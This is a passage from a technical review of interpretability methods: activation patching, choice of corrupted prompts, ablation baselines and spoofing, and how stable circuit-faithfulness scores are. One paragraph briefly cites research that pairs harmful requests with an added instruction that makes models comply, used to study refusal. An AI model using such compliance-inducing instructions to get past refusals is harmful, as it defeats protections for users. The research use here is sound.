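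The two results may differ because the protein corruptions all made the same targeted change, while the new contrasts in CircuitSteer also changed the text's topic and format. All four corruptions removed the matching amino acid in the other copy and left the rest of the sequence alone. They differed in what else they disturbed, which would explain why they identified a shared core of components and a varying number of extra ones. In CircuitSteer, a useful vector can survive the change in topic and format if toxic text still differs from web text mainly in being toxic, but not if format is the largest difference, as with sycophancy.

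The studies also differ in method. Pomerants et al. estimated how each component affects the correct answer, so a component that differs between the prompts without affecting the answer gets a low score. CircuitSteer selects features by how often they are active together and doesn't test each link's effect on the output, so it is more susceptible to irrelevant differences. The level of comparison also matters, because two circuits that share few links can still yield similar averages. Running both methods on the same sets of prompts would show how much each explanation contributes.

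### When there is no matching prompt

Patching usually copies an activation to the same position in the other run, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens. In the experiment on ranges of years, Zhang and Nanda kept only years that the model splits into two tokens of two digits each. They prefer replacement but accept noise when the prompts can't be aligned or the key word has no suitable counterpart.

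Noise introduces the opposite risk, that the model recovers from the corruption. Heimersheim and Nanda report that if the noise is only slightly weaker than in the original experiments on factual recall, the model can still answer correctly. The corrupted run then shows the behaviour the noise was meant to remove, so patching has little to restore.

Other behaviours have no natural minimal pair. Replacing one word of a harmful request can make it harmless, but this changes the subject as well as the model's decision to refuse. Saadatinia and colleagues instead compared the same harmful request with and without an added instruction that leads the model to comply. This keeps the subject fixed, although the two runs still differ in the added instruction. They took the activations at the first generated token, so the prompts could have different lengths.

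Researchers can also generate corrupted prompts automatically by filling a template with random names, pairing existing prompts of equal length or applying a substitution rule, but these prompts need checking. Pomerants and colleagues kept only sequences that the model completed reliably and for which the corruption changed its prediction. As a control, they applied the same corruption to a segment equally far from the copy with the missing amino acid, but on the other side. This did much less harm, so the effect came from losing the repeat rather than from general damage to the sequence.

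These filters limit what the results apply to. Corruption did less harm in natural proteins than in random sequences, which suggests that the rest of a natural protein also helps the model predict the missing amino acid. Keeping only cases where corruption changes the prediction probably excludes many where the rest of the protein is enough to predict the amino acid.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, make alignment harder still. Even two answers to the same prompt can differ in length and wording, so there is often no corresponding token to patch. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They take a response the model has already written, run it after two different prompts, and compare the next-token probabilities at each position of the response.

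They applied this to Gemma-4-E4B-it and to DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model that learned to reason from a larger one. The models judged descriptions of ethical conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the person describing the conflict was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% in the DeepSeek model. The researchers searched 500 responses from each model and found only 4 from Gemma and 113 from the DeepSeek model that openly acknowledged the suggestion.

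Because the suggestion makes one prompt longer, Im and colleagues trained a small network to edit the residual stream instead of copying activations between prompts. They trained it to make the probabilities after one prompt match those after the other, which removed 47.8% of the KL divergence in the DeepSeek model. Training the network to reproduce the other run's activations removed 20.4% in the same model and could increase the divergence in Gemma.

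Many of the edits that mattered most were at line breaks, indents and punctuation, or at the words of the question. The researchers used these locations to choose positions for activation patching in the original models, and conclude that those positions carry a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. This patching is necessary because the editing network could produce the right probabilities through a different computation from the model's own. Because the response is fixed, both runs contain the same sentences, so the comparison misses any influence the suggestion has by changing an early sentence that then changes the verdict. In mediation analysis, this is called measuring a direct effect, with the written text as the mediator.

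### Narrow pairs and broad sets

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts when searching for components, and large ones when testing a finished circuit. A small difference shows more precisely what information a component carries. It also makes denoising more likely to find something, because fewer parts of the computation need restoring at once, as in the "Nobel Peace" example when only "Nobel" changes. Noising tends to flag too many components, and a small difference reduces their number.

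The same narrowness makes a test of a finished circuit too easy. Suppose a proposed IOI circuit leaves out the heads that signal where the repeated name first appeared. If every corrupted prompt follows the pattern "Alice, Bob … Alice", those heads still signal the first position after the experimenter has noised everything outside the circuit, so the circuit passes despite omitting them. Prompts like "Alice, Bob … Charlie" would remove that signal and reveal the omission. The researcher would still need narrow pairs to find out whether the missing information was the name, its position or the fact that it was repeated.

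## What should replace an activation when it is ablated?

Researchers often ablate a component to measure its importance, and the result can depend heavily on what replaces its activation. The replacement can be zero or the component's average activation, neither of which needs a second prompt, or it can be the component's activation on a corrupted prompt.

### Six replacement values

Let A(x) be a component's activation on prompt x, and let M(x, a) be the model's output on x when the experimenter sets that activation to a. Let X′ be a prompt drawn at random from the same task, and let c(x) be the corrupted prompt paired with x.

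| Ablation | Replacement value | What it removes | What it keeps or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything, including whatever the component outputs on every prompt | Nothing from the component, though later layers may react to the zero itself |
| Mean | Average of A(X′) | Whatever distinguishes x from the task's other prompts | What those prompts have in common |
| Resample | A(X′) | The same | Detailed information about the wrong prompt |
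| Counterfactual | A(c(x)) | What differs between x and c(x) | What x and c(x) share, plus what is new in c(x) |
| Counterfactual mean | Average of A(c(X′)) | Whatever is specific to x, and whatever the corruption removes from every prompt | What the corrupted prompts have in common |
| Optimal | The constant a* | Whatever distinguishes x from the task's other prompts | Whatever value suits the task's prompts best on average |

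Li and Janson introduced the last of these and define it as

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(X, a), M(X)) over the task's prompts X

where M(X) is the model's ordinary output and L measures how far the ablated output is from it. For language models they use the KL divergence.

An ablation is called total if the replacement value is independent of the input x. Counterfactual ablation is only partial, because the counterfactual input c(x) usually shares most of its words with x. Adding noise to an activation is also partial, because the original value still contributes to the sum.

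Even a mean activation can accidentally preserve information about the prompt. The IOI prompts differ in length, and only the longest has a token at the last position, so the mean there is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

The names are not standard. Both *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) use "resample ablation" for the method labeled "counterfactual ablation" in the table.

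### Deletion and spoofing

According to Li and Janson, a replacement can harm the output in two ways. Deletion removes information about the prompt x that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The new value may make the model treat x as a different prompt, or it may conflict with information from other components and produce a state that never occurred in training.

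Ablating an activation can remove its information or replace it with false information, which is called spoofing. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, relies entirely on one component to tell them apart, and normally gives the correct label a probability of 1. If the component's information were missing, a sensible output would be 0.5 for each label, with a KL divergence from the normal output of log 2, or about 0.69. If an experimenter instead inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the divergence is infinite. The inserted activation is one that occurs normally, so using only realistic values doesn't prevent spoofing.

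An even simpler case shows that spoofing can account for all of a component's measured importance. Suppose a component is 1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and the model outputs the component's absolute value, which is always 1. The table gives the average squared error after each kind of ablation for this model and for a second model that outputs the component's value unchanged.

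| Replacement | First model (absolute value) | Second model (value unchanged) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 |
| Mean, which is also 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 0 | 2 |
| Optimal constant | 0 (with a* = 1 or −1) | 1 (with a* = 0) |

In the first model, zero and mean ablation make the component look important because they reduce the output from 1 to 0. But the correct output does not depend on the sign, and the model produces it with either of the component's normal values. The output falls only because both methods insert a value that the component never takes.

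In the second model, the sign matters, and replacing it with a constant can't bring the error below 1. Resampling gives the right answer half of the time and is off by 2 otherwise, so its average squared error is 2, half of which is spoofing. Zero ablation gives an error of 1 in both models, so it can't distinguish the one that uses the sign from the one that ignores it.

The mean is the best constant in the second model because the output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared error. Li and Janson present optimal ablation as extending mean ablation to cases where these conditions don't hold.

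### Why no independent replacement does better

The optimal constant a* gives the smallest average loss of any replacement that is independent of the prompt. To prove this, let g(a) be the average loss when the component has the same value a on every prompt. If the replacement is random but independent of the prompt, its average loss is an average of g(a) over the values it takes, which can't be lower than the smallest value of g, g(a*). In the second model above, g(1) and g(−1) are both 2, so resampling gives 2, while g(0) is 1.

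Li and Janson conclude that any loss above that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing, since the constant a* gives the model no extra information about the prompt and still results in a lower loss. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement value depends on the prompt and can carry useful information about it.

In practice, they find the constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it with gradient descent. They applied all six methods to GPT-2 small on the IOI task, ablating each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs separately. The gap in the table is the increase in loss caused by each ablation.

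| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, spoofing therefore accounted for about 89% of the gap under zero ablation and two thirds of the gap under mean ablation. The true shares may be higher, because the optimal constant can also cause spoofing. If a component always carries precise information about the input, there may be no value that means "unknown".

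Li and Janson take the high correlation with counterfactual ablation as further support, because a well-matched corrupted prompt also introduces little conflicting information. The two methods must still differ a lot for a minority of components, because the median gaps are close but the average gap is more than eight times as large with counterfactual ablation.

The amount of spoofing also depends on the prompts. Prompts for the task of completing a range of years all share one sentence template, so a random prompt differs from the original only in a noun and the years. IOI prompts come from several templates, and resampling often replaces the activation at one word with that at an unrelated word. Li and Janson found that resampling caused a relatively high loss on IOI and a relatively low loss on the years task.

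Some measurements are less sensitive to the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated its search for backup heads with zeros, means, resampled values and random values of a typical size, and its ranking of the heads remained stable. The method ablates each candidate head both alone and together with the main heads, using the same replacement each time, so any harm the replacement does in both conditions cancels out.

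### Is the optimal constant the right baseline?

Li and Janson call their method canonical in a certain sense because it uniquely measures how well the model could have done on the task without the component. Someone who thinks this is the right quantity to measure has good reason to use the optimal constant, but the result depends on the task and the loss.

If every prompt in a task is English, a component that only detects that the text is English gets no credit, just as it gets none from patching between two English prompts. The optimal constant is the component's usual value, so the gap is zero even if the model couldn't answer without that signal.

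The best constant to replace an activation with depends on the loss, even in a simple linear model. If a component's activation is 0 on 90% of prompts and 10 on the rest, and the model outputs that value, the best constant is 1 for squared error but 0 for absolute error. Li and Janson also compare the ablated model's predictions with the original model's predictions instead of the correct answers. A component that only adds random errors then counts as important, because removing it changes the predictions.

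In another experiment, the aim of the fitting affected the result more directly. Li and Janson repeated the tracing of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, but corrupted the subject by replacing its embeddings with a fitted constant instead of adding noise. Restoring the attention outputs of five neighbouring layers at the end of the prompt recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% under noise. But they had fitted the constant to minimise the probability still missing after restoration, so the fitting itself produced part of the higher peak. The low values elsewhere are more informative, since the same fitting should have raised those too. For groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23, the average effect was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

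The optimal constant can also be a value the component never produces. In the second model of the earlier example, it is 0, although the component's output is always 1 or −1. Li and Janson limit this problem by fitting each head's constant before the head's final matrix multiplication, so the constant can't write to the residual stream in directions the head never uses.

A fitted replacement value could still activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. This may be unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms waste capacity. But the backup heads in the IOI circuit are a reason for doubt, since they largely take over when the main name movers are disabled.

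A low optimal gap is also weak evidence about what a component carries. *Beyond Importance* (2026) separates a component's importance from its content by comparing the effect of swapping in its activation from another prompt with the effect of deleting its content. In GPT-2 small, on 500 pairs of prompts about facts, swapping had a larger effect than mean ablation for both components the paper examines most closely. The paper interprets this as a sign that they carry content that distinguishes one fact from another. The first layer's MLP ranked highest under swapping, zero ablation and mean ablation.

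*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, independently tested optimal constants. It used attribution patching to find circuits with three kinds of replacement, then measured how far the circuits' behaviour was from the full model's. For IOI in GPT-2, this distance was 0.03 with counterfactual activations, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. However, the scoring also used counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found in the same way. In a model built to contain a known circuit, where the researchers could check the selected connections directly, counterfactual activations scored slightly worse (0.73, where 1 is perfect) than means (0.78) and optimal constants (0.77). This was not a full test of Li and Janson's method, because the researchers fitted the constants before the search instead of together with the circuit, to save computation.

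### When does zero mean "absent"?

Zero is an arbitrary value for an attention head's output, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Suppose a head's output in some direction is always between 9 and 11, and the later layers have adapted to that range. Setting the output to zero changes it much more than any change of prompt would, and removes a constant contribution that doesn't depend on the current input.

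Zero ablation can also make a result look too good. When *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a circuit and replaced everything outside it, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros but in 3% with resampled values, partly because zeroing also removes the components that work against the predicted token.

Some training methods, such as dropout, may teach later layers to treat zero as a missing value. But Li and Janson note that retraining with dropout changes the model under study. Dropout also encourages redundancy, which makes the computation harder to locate.

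Zero is a more natural baseline for sparse learned features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLPs from such features (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Each feature's activation is zero unless its input exceeds a threshold, and a zero means that the model has not detected what the feature represents. Zero is also the usual value, since only about a hundred of at least 300,000 features were active at a typical token.

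From these features, Ameisen and colleagues construct attribution graphs, which show how the active features on a prompt affect one another and the output. The strength of the connection from a feature s to a later feature t is

connection strength = activation of s × weight from s to t

Holding the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed makes the input to a target t the sum of its incoming connections. The connection from a source s therefore measures how much that input would fall if s were zero and everything else stayed the same. This connection equals wx, the weight times the activation of s, and its implicit baseline is zero.

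For example, the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" links features for Michael Jordan to features for basketball. The implicit alternative is a prompt on which the model has not detected Jordan, rather than a prompt about a tennis player, which would activate other features. An inactive feature always contributes zero in such a graph, even if its absence distinguishes this prompt from another. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* therefore computes effects only for active features.

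The graphs also contain connections from the token embeddings and from the part of the MLP output that the features don't reproduce. The formula implies a baseline of zero for these too, but zero doesn't mean "absent" for either.

When Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by intervening on the model, they used a different baseline, usually minus the feature's original activation, which is a value the feature can't take by itself. If the effect is linear, this doubles the effect of setting the feature to zero, because a − (−a) = 2a. On the problem 36 + 59, negating the features for a number ending in 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. Such tests can confirm that a connection exists and has the predicted direction, but the size of the change isn't directly comparable with the connection strength in the graph.

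### Controlling for the size of the change

Even a sensible replacement value changes the activation, and any change of that size at that point may disrupt the network. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision models are image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the parts of an image in sequence.

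Mean ablation adds d = mean − x to a block's output x. As a control, Kousar and Zia added d with its entries shuffled. If d is (3, 0, −1), the control might add (0, −1, 3). Both changes have the same length and enter the network at the same place, but the shuffled one no longer relates to what the block computed. Unlike the random-direction controls in amnesic probing, this control moves the output as far as the ablation does.

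In MambaVision-T, the smallest of three versions, mean ablation of one attention block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any of the other 11 blocks did. The control, which used shuffled changes, lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average, so the block's rank as most important in an ordinary ablation study would not be evidence that it computes anything special. Across all 12 blocks, the average difference between ablation and control was only 0.016 points.

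The controls gave different results in two attention-only models than in MambaVision-T. Mean ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the control in DeiT-Small, and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. Part of the difference arises because ablating a single block did little damage in MambaVision-T, averaging 0.34 points compared with 2.10 and 1.66 in the attention-only models. On a scale where 0 means that the controls fully reproduce the damage and 1 means that the differences are as large as the damage, MambaVision-T scored 0.20, close to Swin-T's 0.24 and far below DeiT-Small's 0.91.

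Shuffling the change can do unusual damage. In DeiT-Small's first layer, it lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for mean ablation, possibly because shuffling puts large values where the network expects small ones. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried flipping the signs of randomly chosen numbers in d, which keeps each number's size and position. In MambaVision-T, this gave nearly the same average result as shuffling.

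The control also leaves the block's original output in place and adds a disturbance to it, whereas mean ablation removes the information. Equal damage could therefore come from spoofing under the control and from deletion under mean ablation. The study shows that a single ablation score proves little about a block's content, but it doesn't show that the content is unimportant.

The size of the change also complicates comparisons between replacement values. Replacing an activation with an independent sample typically moves it about √2 times as far as replacing it with the mean. In MambaVision-T, resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven blocks and significantly less in none. The same difference in size might explain part of the gap between swapping and mean ablation in *Beyond Importance*.

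The effect of mean ablation also depends on which inputs are used to compute the mean. When Kousar and Zia gave MambaVision-T larger images, mean ablation did 0.23 points more damage than the control on average. This difference disappeared when they reused the means from smaller images.

Ablating several blocks together gave clearer evidence that their content matters. Removing all six attention blocks from MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, while the effects of removing each one separately added up to only about 3. Shuffled changes to the same six blocks lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, even when Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle for neighbouring blocks so that the changes could still reinforce one another.

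## Do judgements about circuits survive a change of baseline?

A circuit is a claim about many components at once. Researchers usually test it by ablating its complement, which is everything in the model outside the circuit. If the claim is right, the model should behave much as before. A common score is the share of the logit difference that remains:

logit difference recovered = 100% × (logit difference with the complement ablated) / (logit difference of the full model)

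Suppose the full model gives the correct answer, "Mary", a logit of 14 and "John" a logit of 10, a difference of 4. If the circuit alone gives them 13 and 10, it recovers 75% of the difference. If it gives them 13 and 8, it recovers 125%, which can happen when the ablation removes heads that reduce the logit difference. A score of 125% is no better than 75%, because the circuit's logit difference is off by 1 in both cases. A negative score means that the circuit gives "John" the higher logit.

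Other papers use "faithfulness" for slightly different ratios. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* first subtracts the logit difference that remains after ablating everything, so an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. If that remainder is 1 in the example, the circuit that recovered 75% scores (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 67%.

### Six choices behind one score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation experiment on a circuit.

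| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, attention heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features |
| What to replace | A component's whole output, a single connection, or a full path |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, noise, or the value from another prompt |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Noising a clean run, or denoising a corrupted run |
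| Set | The circuit, or its complement |

They compared seven earlier studies, including those by Vig, Meng and Wang and their colleagues, and found that no two had made the same six choices, though some came close. For example, the studies of year ranges and of sports players both replaced paths outside the circuit with values from corrupted prompts, but one did so at all token positions and the other only at selected ones.

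The expected result depends on the direction of patching and on which components are patched. Noising the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and denoising it should restore it. The behaviour should survive noising of the circuit's complement, but denoising the complement should not bring it back. Some of these tests are easier to pass than others. Denoising a circuit's components can let information about the clean prompt leave them through connections outside the circuit, which noising every such connection prevents.

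### Three circuits tested again

Wang and colleagues had tested their IOI circuit by replacing the heads outside it with mean activations from prompts with three unrelated names. They distinguished token positions, and the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other choices:

- Replacing connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores.
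- Values from a single corrupted prompt gave lower scores than means did, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only those the circuit specifies, consistently lowered the scores.
- Computing the mean from more prompts raised the scores, and so did putting the repeated name first in the sentence.

Wang and his co-authors described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the version that replaces connections at those positions matches their hypothesis best. That version gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues suggest that this result would have made Wang's team less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include other connections.

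*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* quantifies the effect of the replacement value. In the table's docstring task, a four-layer model with no MLPs has to name the next argument in the description of a Python function.

| Circuit | Mean | Value from a corrupted prompt | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, the original 26 heads | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| IOI, found by Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
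| Docstring, 8 heads found by hand | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Docstring, 129 connections found by ACDC | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.01 |

Changing the baseline changes the circuits' ranking as well as their scores. The manual circuits score closer to the ideal of 1 than the automatic ones under mean ablation, but further from it when ablation uses values from a corrupted prompt. For IOI, part of this reversal is due to selection, because the researchers chose the Edge Pruning circuit by its score under corrupted-prompt ablation. They took the docstring circuits as fixed reference points, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

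Miller and colleagues also found that the docstring circuit scored better with mean baselines when they replaced connections. The circuit scored poorly when they kept its heads active only at the token positions its discoverers had specified, which suggests that the heads contribute significantly at other positions.

The most extreme result came from the sports-player circuit, which completes "Phil Simms plays the sport of" with "football". The model chooses among three sports, so guessing gives 33% accuracy, and mean-ablating the whole model gave about the same. Ablating with values from corrupted prompts reduced the accuracy of both the fully ablated model and the circuit to 0%, because the corrupted prompt always contains a player of a different sport. In Li and Janson's terms, the replacement had spoofed the model. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original study,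 whose aim was to find where the model recalls the sport, not to isolate a complete circuit.

### Why single prompts get absurd scores

The 87% for IOI is the average logit difference of the circuit divided by the average logit difference of the model. One could also compute the percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 98%, while averaging the percentages (75% and 1,000%) gives 538%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They consider this spread a serious problem, since very high and very low scores could cancel and give a circuit a good average.

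Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider most of the variance in faithfulness scores harmless. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance of a faithfulness score from 1, on sentences where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. The worst scores came from prompts on which the full model's output hardly differed between the clean and corrupted versions. Computing faithfulness involves dividing by this difference, which was close to zero. Before division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts than on others.

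Wu and his co-authors also explain why small circuits do relatively badly on prompts that the model reacts to weakly. When a model reacts strongly, its most important connections contribute much more than usual and the minor ones only a little more. When it reacts weakly, the minor connections that the circuit leaves out account for a larger share of a small total. Wu and his co-authors therefore prefer to divide the averages, which gives these prompts less weight.

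This explains the outliers well, but it doesn't show that circuits match the model on individual prompts. Showing that requires a measure without a denominator, such as whether the circuit and the model choose the same answer.

### Does a circuit explain the model's mistakes?

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* computes this measure separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. In the IOI test, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The table shows how often each circuit's answer matched the model's, first on the prompts the model got right and then on those it got wrong. EAP-IG is attribution patching for connections, with the gradient averaged over points between the corrupted and clean prompts.

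| Circuit | Mean | Value from a corrupted prompt | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, the original 26 heads | 99.5% / 15.2% | 91.2% / 40.6% | 100.0% / 10.0% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 99.1% / 41.7% | 97.8% / 51.4% | 99.8% / 44.0% |
| Docstring, 8 heads found by hand | 77.1% / 35.8% | 47.2% / 38.9% | 81.6% / 42.5% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 65.6% / 69.4% | 66.3% / 66.3% | 89.9% / 60.0% |

With mean ablation, the original IOI circuit does better at the task than the full model, choosing the wrong name on about 0.6% of prompts compared with 0.9%. The circuit is an excellent account of how to solve the task, but it doesn't fully explain GPT-2's behavior because it leaves out whatever causes the mistakes.

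For IOI, the conclusion held with all three replacement values and for every circuit tested, although the size of the gap varied widely. It also held when the researchers compared wrong answers with right ones that the model had preferred by a similarly small margin. Under mean ablation, the original circuit reproduced 94.9% of these right answers and 14.8% of the wrong ones, so small margins alone don't explain why it misses the errors. The docstring results depend much more on the baseline. The manual circuit's gap nearly disappears with values from a corrupted prompt, mainly because the circuit stops reproducing the right answers. The EAP-IG circuit has no such gap under two of the three ablations.

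The researchers then looked for what the IOI circuit was missing. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a token position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Comparable random additions reached at most 41%. With values from corrupted prompts, the additions produced a smaller increase in agreement on errors, from 40.9% to 60.9%.

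Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given. In prompts where the addition had reproduced an error, the researchers replaced that information with what the heads would have carried if the object had been "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of 137 cases. An algorithm for finding the indirect object would not distinguish a bone from a snack, which helps to explain why a circuit that follows such an algorithm does not reproduce these errors.

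### Necessary, but for which task?

Another possible baseline for a circuit is the circuit of a different task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* makes this comparison for six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. A task's circuit consists of the components whose estimated effects rank in the top 10% on at least half of the task's 1,000 prompts.

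They then ablated the circuit itself, not its complement, and measured accuracy on other prompts. As a control, they ablated a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same size and mix of component types.

necessity = (accuracy after ablating the control − accuracy after ablating the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

specificity gap = fall in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average fall from ablating the other tasks' circuits

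If accuracy is normally 80%, and falls to 72% when the control is ablated and 24% when the circuit is ablated, the necessity is 0.6. If ablating the circuits of other tasks reduces accuracy to 26% on average, the specificity gap is only 2 points. The researchers set the ablated activations to zero, then repeated the tests using mean activations over corrupted prompts instead. Their second search method, RelP, replaces the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation.

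| Units and search method | Necessity, zero → mean | Specificity gap in points, zero → mean |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 0.56 → 0.59 | 0.7 → 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 0.11 → 0.14 | 5.4 → 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 → 0.49 | 29.4 → 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 → 0.45 | 26.8 → 30.7 |

Ablating a circuit made of heads and MLPs damaged its own task little more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. Circuits made of neurons were far more specific, but with either search method they covered less than 5% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt. Both findings held when the ablation used means instead of zeros. The researchers didn't test values from individual corrupted prompts, and they changed only the final ablation, not the contrast used to find the circuits.

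The search method mattered more than the replacement value. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Someone who compared circuits from different methods could therefore conclude that two models solve a task differently when only the search methods differ.

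Many of the shared components are MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. A closely matched corrupted prompt doesn't remove such general-purpose blocks from the results, because a block that processes every word also processes the one that changed. The researchers acknowledge that this sharing may reflect how models work rather than a defect in the circuits.

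### New prompts and new wording

Circuits can also change when a researcher draws new prompts from the same distribution. Wu and colleagues attribute part of this to the way EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient along the path by the total change in an activation, even if most of that change happens where the gradient is small. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 10, and from 0.1 to 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. The true effect is 0.1 × 10 = 1, but EAP-IG estimates 1 × 5 = 5. They instead multiply each step's gradient by that step's change, which gives 1. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits found this way overlapped with one another at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

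A better estimate didn't remove the differences between sentence templates. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual verb-agreement prompts fell into two groups according to their templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues found that circuits also varied with the template in the IOI and year-range tasks, and in a second model. They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can be worded in countless ways.

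For verb agreement, however, the templates differ in more than wording. In "The book from the tables", the corrupted prompt changes the second word, so the model has to carry the noun's number to the end of the prompt. In "The teachers the parents", it changes the last word, where the model makes its prediction. Some of the difference between circuits may therefore come from the position of the changed word. The IOI templates are better evidence because every corrupted prompt replaces the second mention of the repeated name with a third name.

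Wu and colleagues also swapped the circuits of two verb-agreement prompts. Each score below is the probability of the verbs that fit the clean prompt minus the probability of the verbs that don't.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| A prompt beginning "The teachers the" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

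The senators' circuit made the model favour the wrong verb form on the other prompt. Wu and his co-authors describe this as driving the output in the opposite direction, but the negative score alone doesn't establish that. Everything outside the circuit keeps its corrupted value, so a circuit that carried no relevant information would leave the score the same as on the corrupted prompt. That score should also be negative, since the corrupted prompt calls for the other verb form, but Wu and his co-authors don't report it. The swap does show that a circuit can work well on one prompt and fail completely on another from the same task.

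They also found that training a model to have few nonzero weights, which tends to produce smaller circuits, did not make it use one circuit for all templates. When the task was to close a quotation mark in Python code, the average overlap between the templates' circuits was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a dense model of similar quality.

### What a common benchmark settles

One response to so many choices is to standardize them. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark supplies prompts paired with corrupted versions and splits them into training and test sets. For subtraction, the corrupted prompts have random numbers. For IOI, they swap the roles of the two names, which changes the correct answer.

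The benchmark also scores circuits at ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* describes CPR as the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and CMD as the area between that curve and the ideal value of 1. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size would score about 1.2 on CPR and 0.2 on CMD, while one whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0.8 would score about 0.8 and 0.2. CPR therefore rewards circuits for outperforming the model, whereas CMD penalises any departure from the model's performance.

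A common standard makes comparisons between search methods fairer, because no method can gain an advantage from an easier ablation. Using several sizes also prevents researchers from reporting only the size with the best result. But the areas give most weight to large circuits, because sizes between 10% and 100% of the connections make up 90% of the range. The small circuits that people hope to understand therefore contribute little to the total.

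Circuits can also score well despite the failures described above. On difficult science questions, the circuits for Gemma-2-2B had a nearly perfect CPR of 1.002 and a CMD of 0.055. The circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced only 54.4% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 80.3% of its right ones.

The benchmark also does not fix a single contrast for each task. For the science questions, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* used the benchmark's corrupted prompts that replace the answer letters with numbers, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used those that change the order of the answers. A component that represents "the second option is correct" behaves differently only when the order changes. The two studies' circuits therefore capture different aspects of the model, even though they come from the same benchmark questions. If every study used the same contrast, their results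 would agree more, but researchers could not tell whether the results depended on that contrast.

### Unstable claims or incomplete ones?

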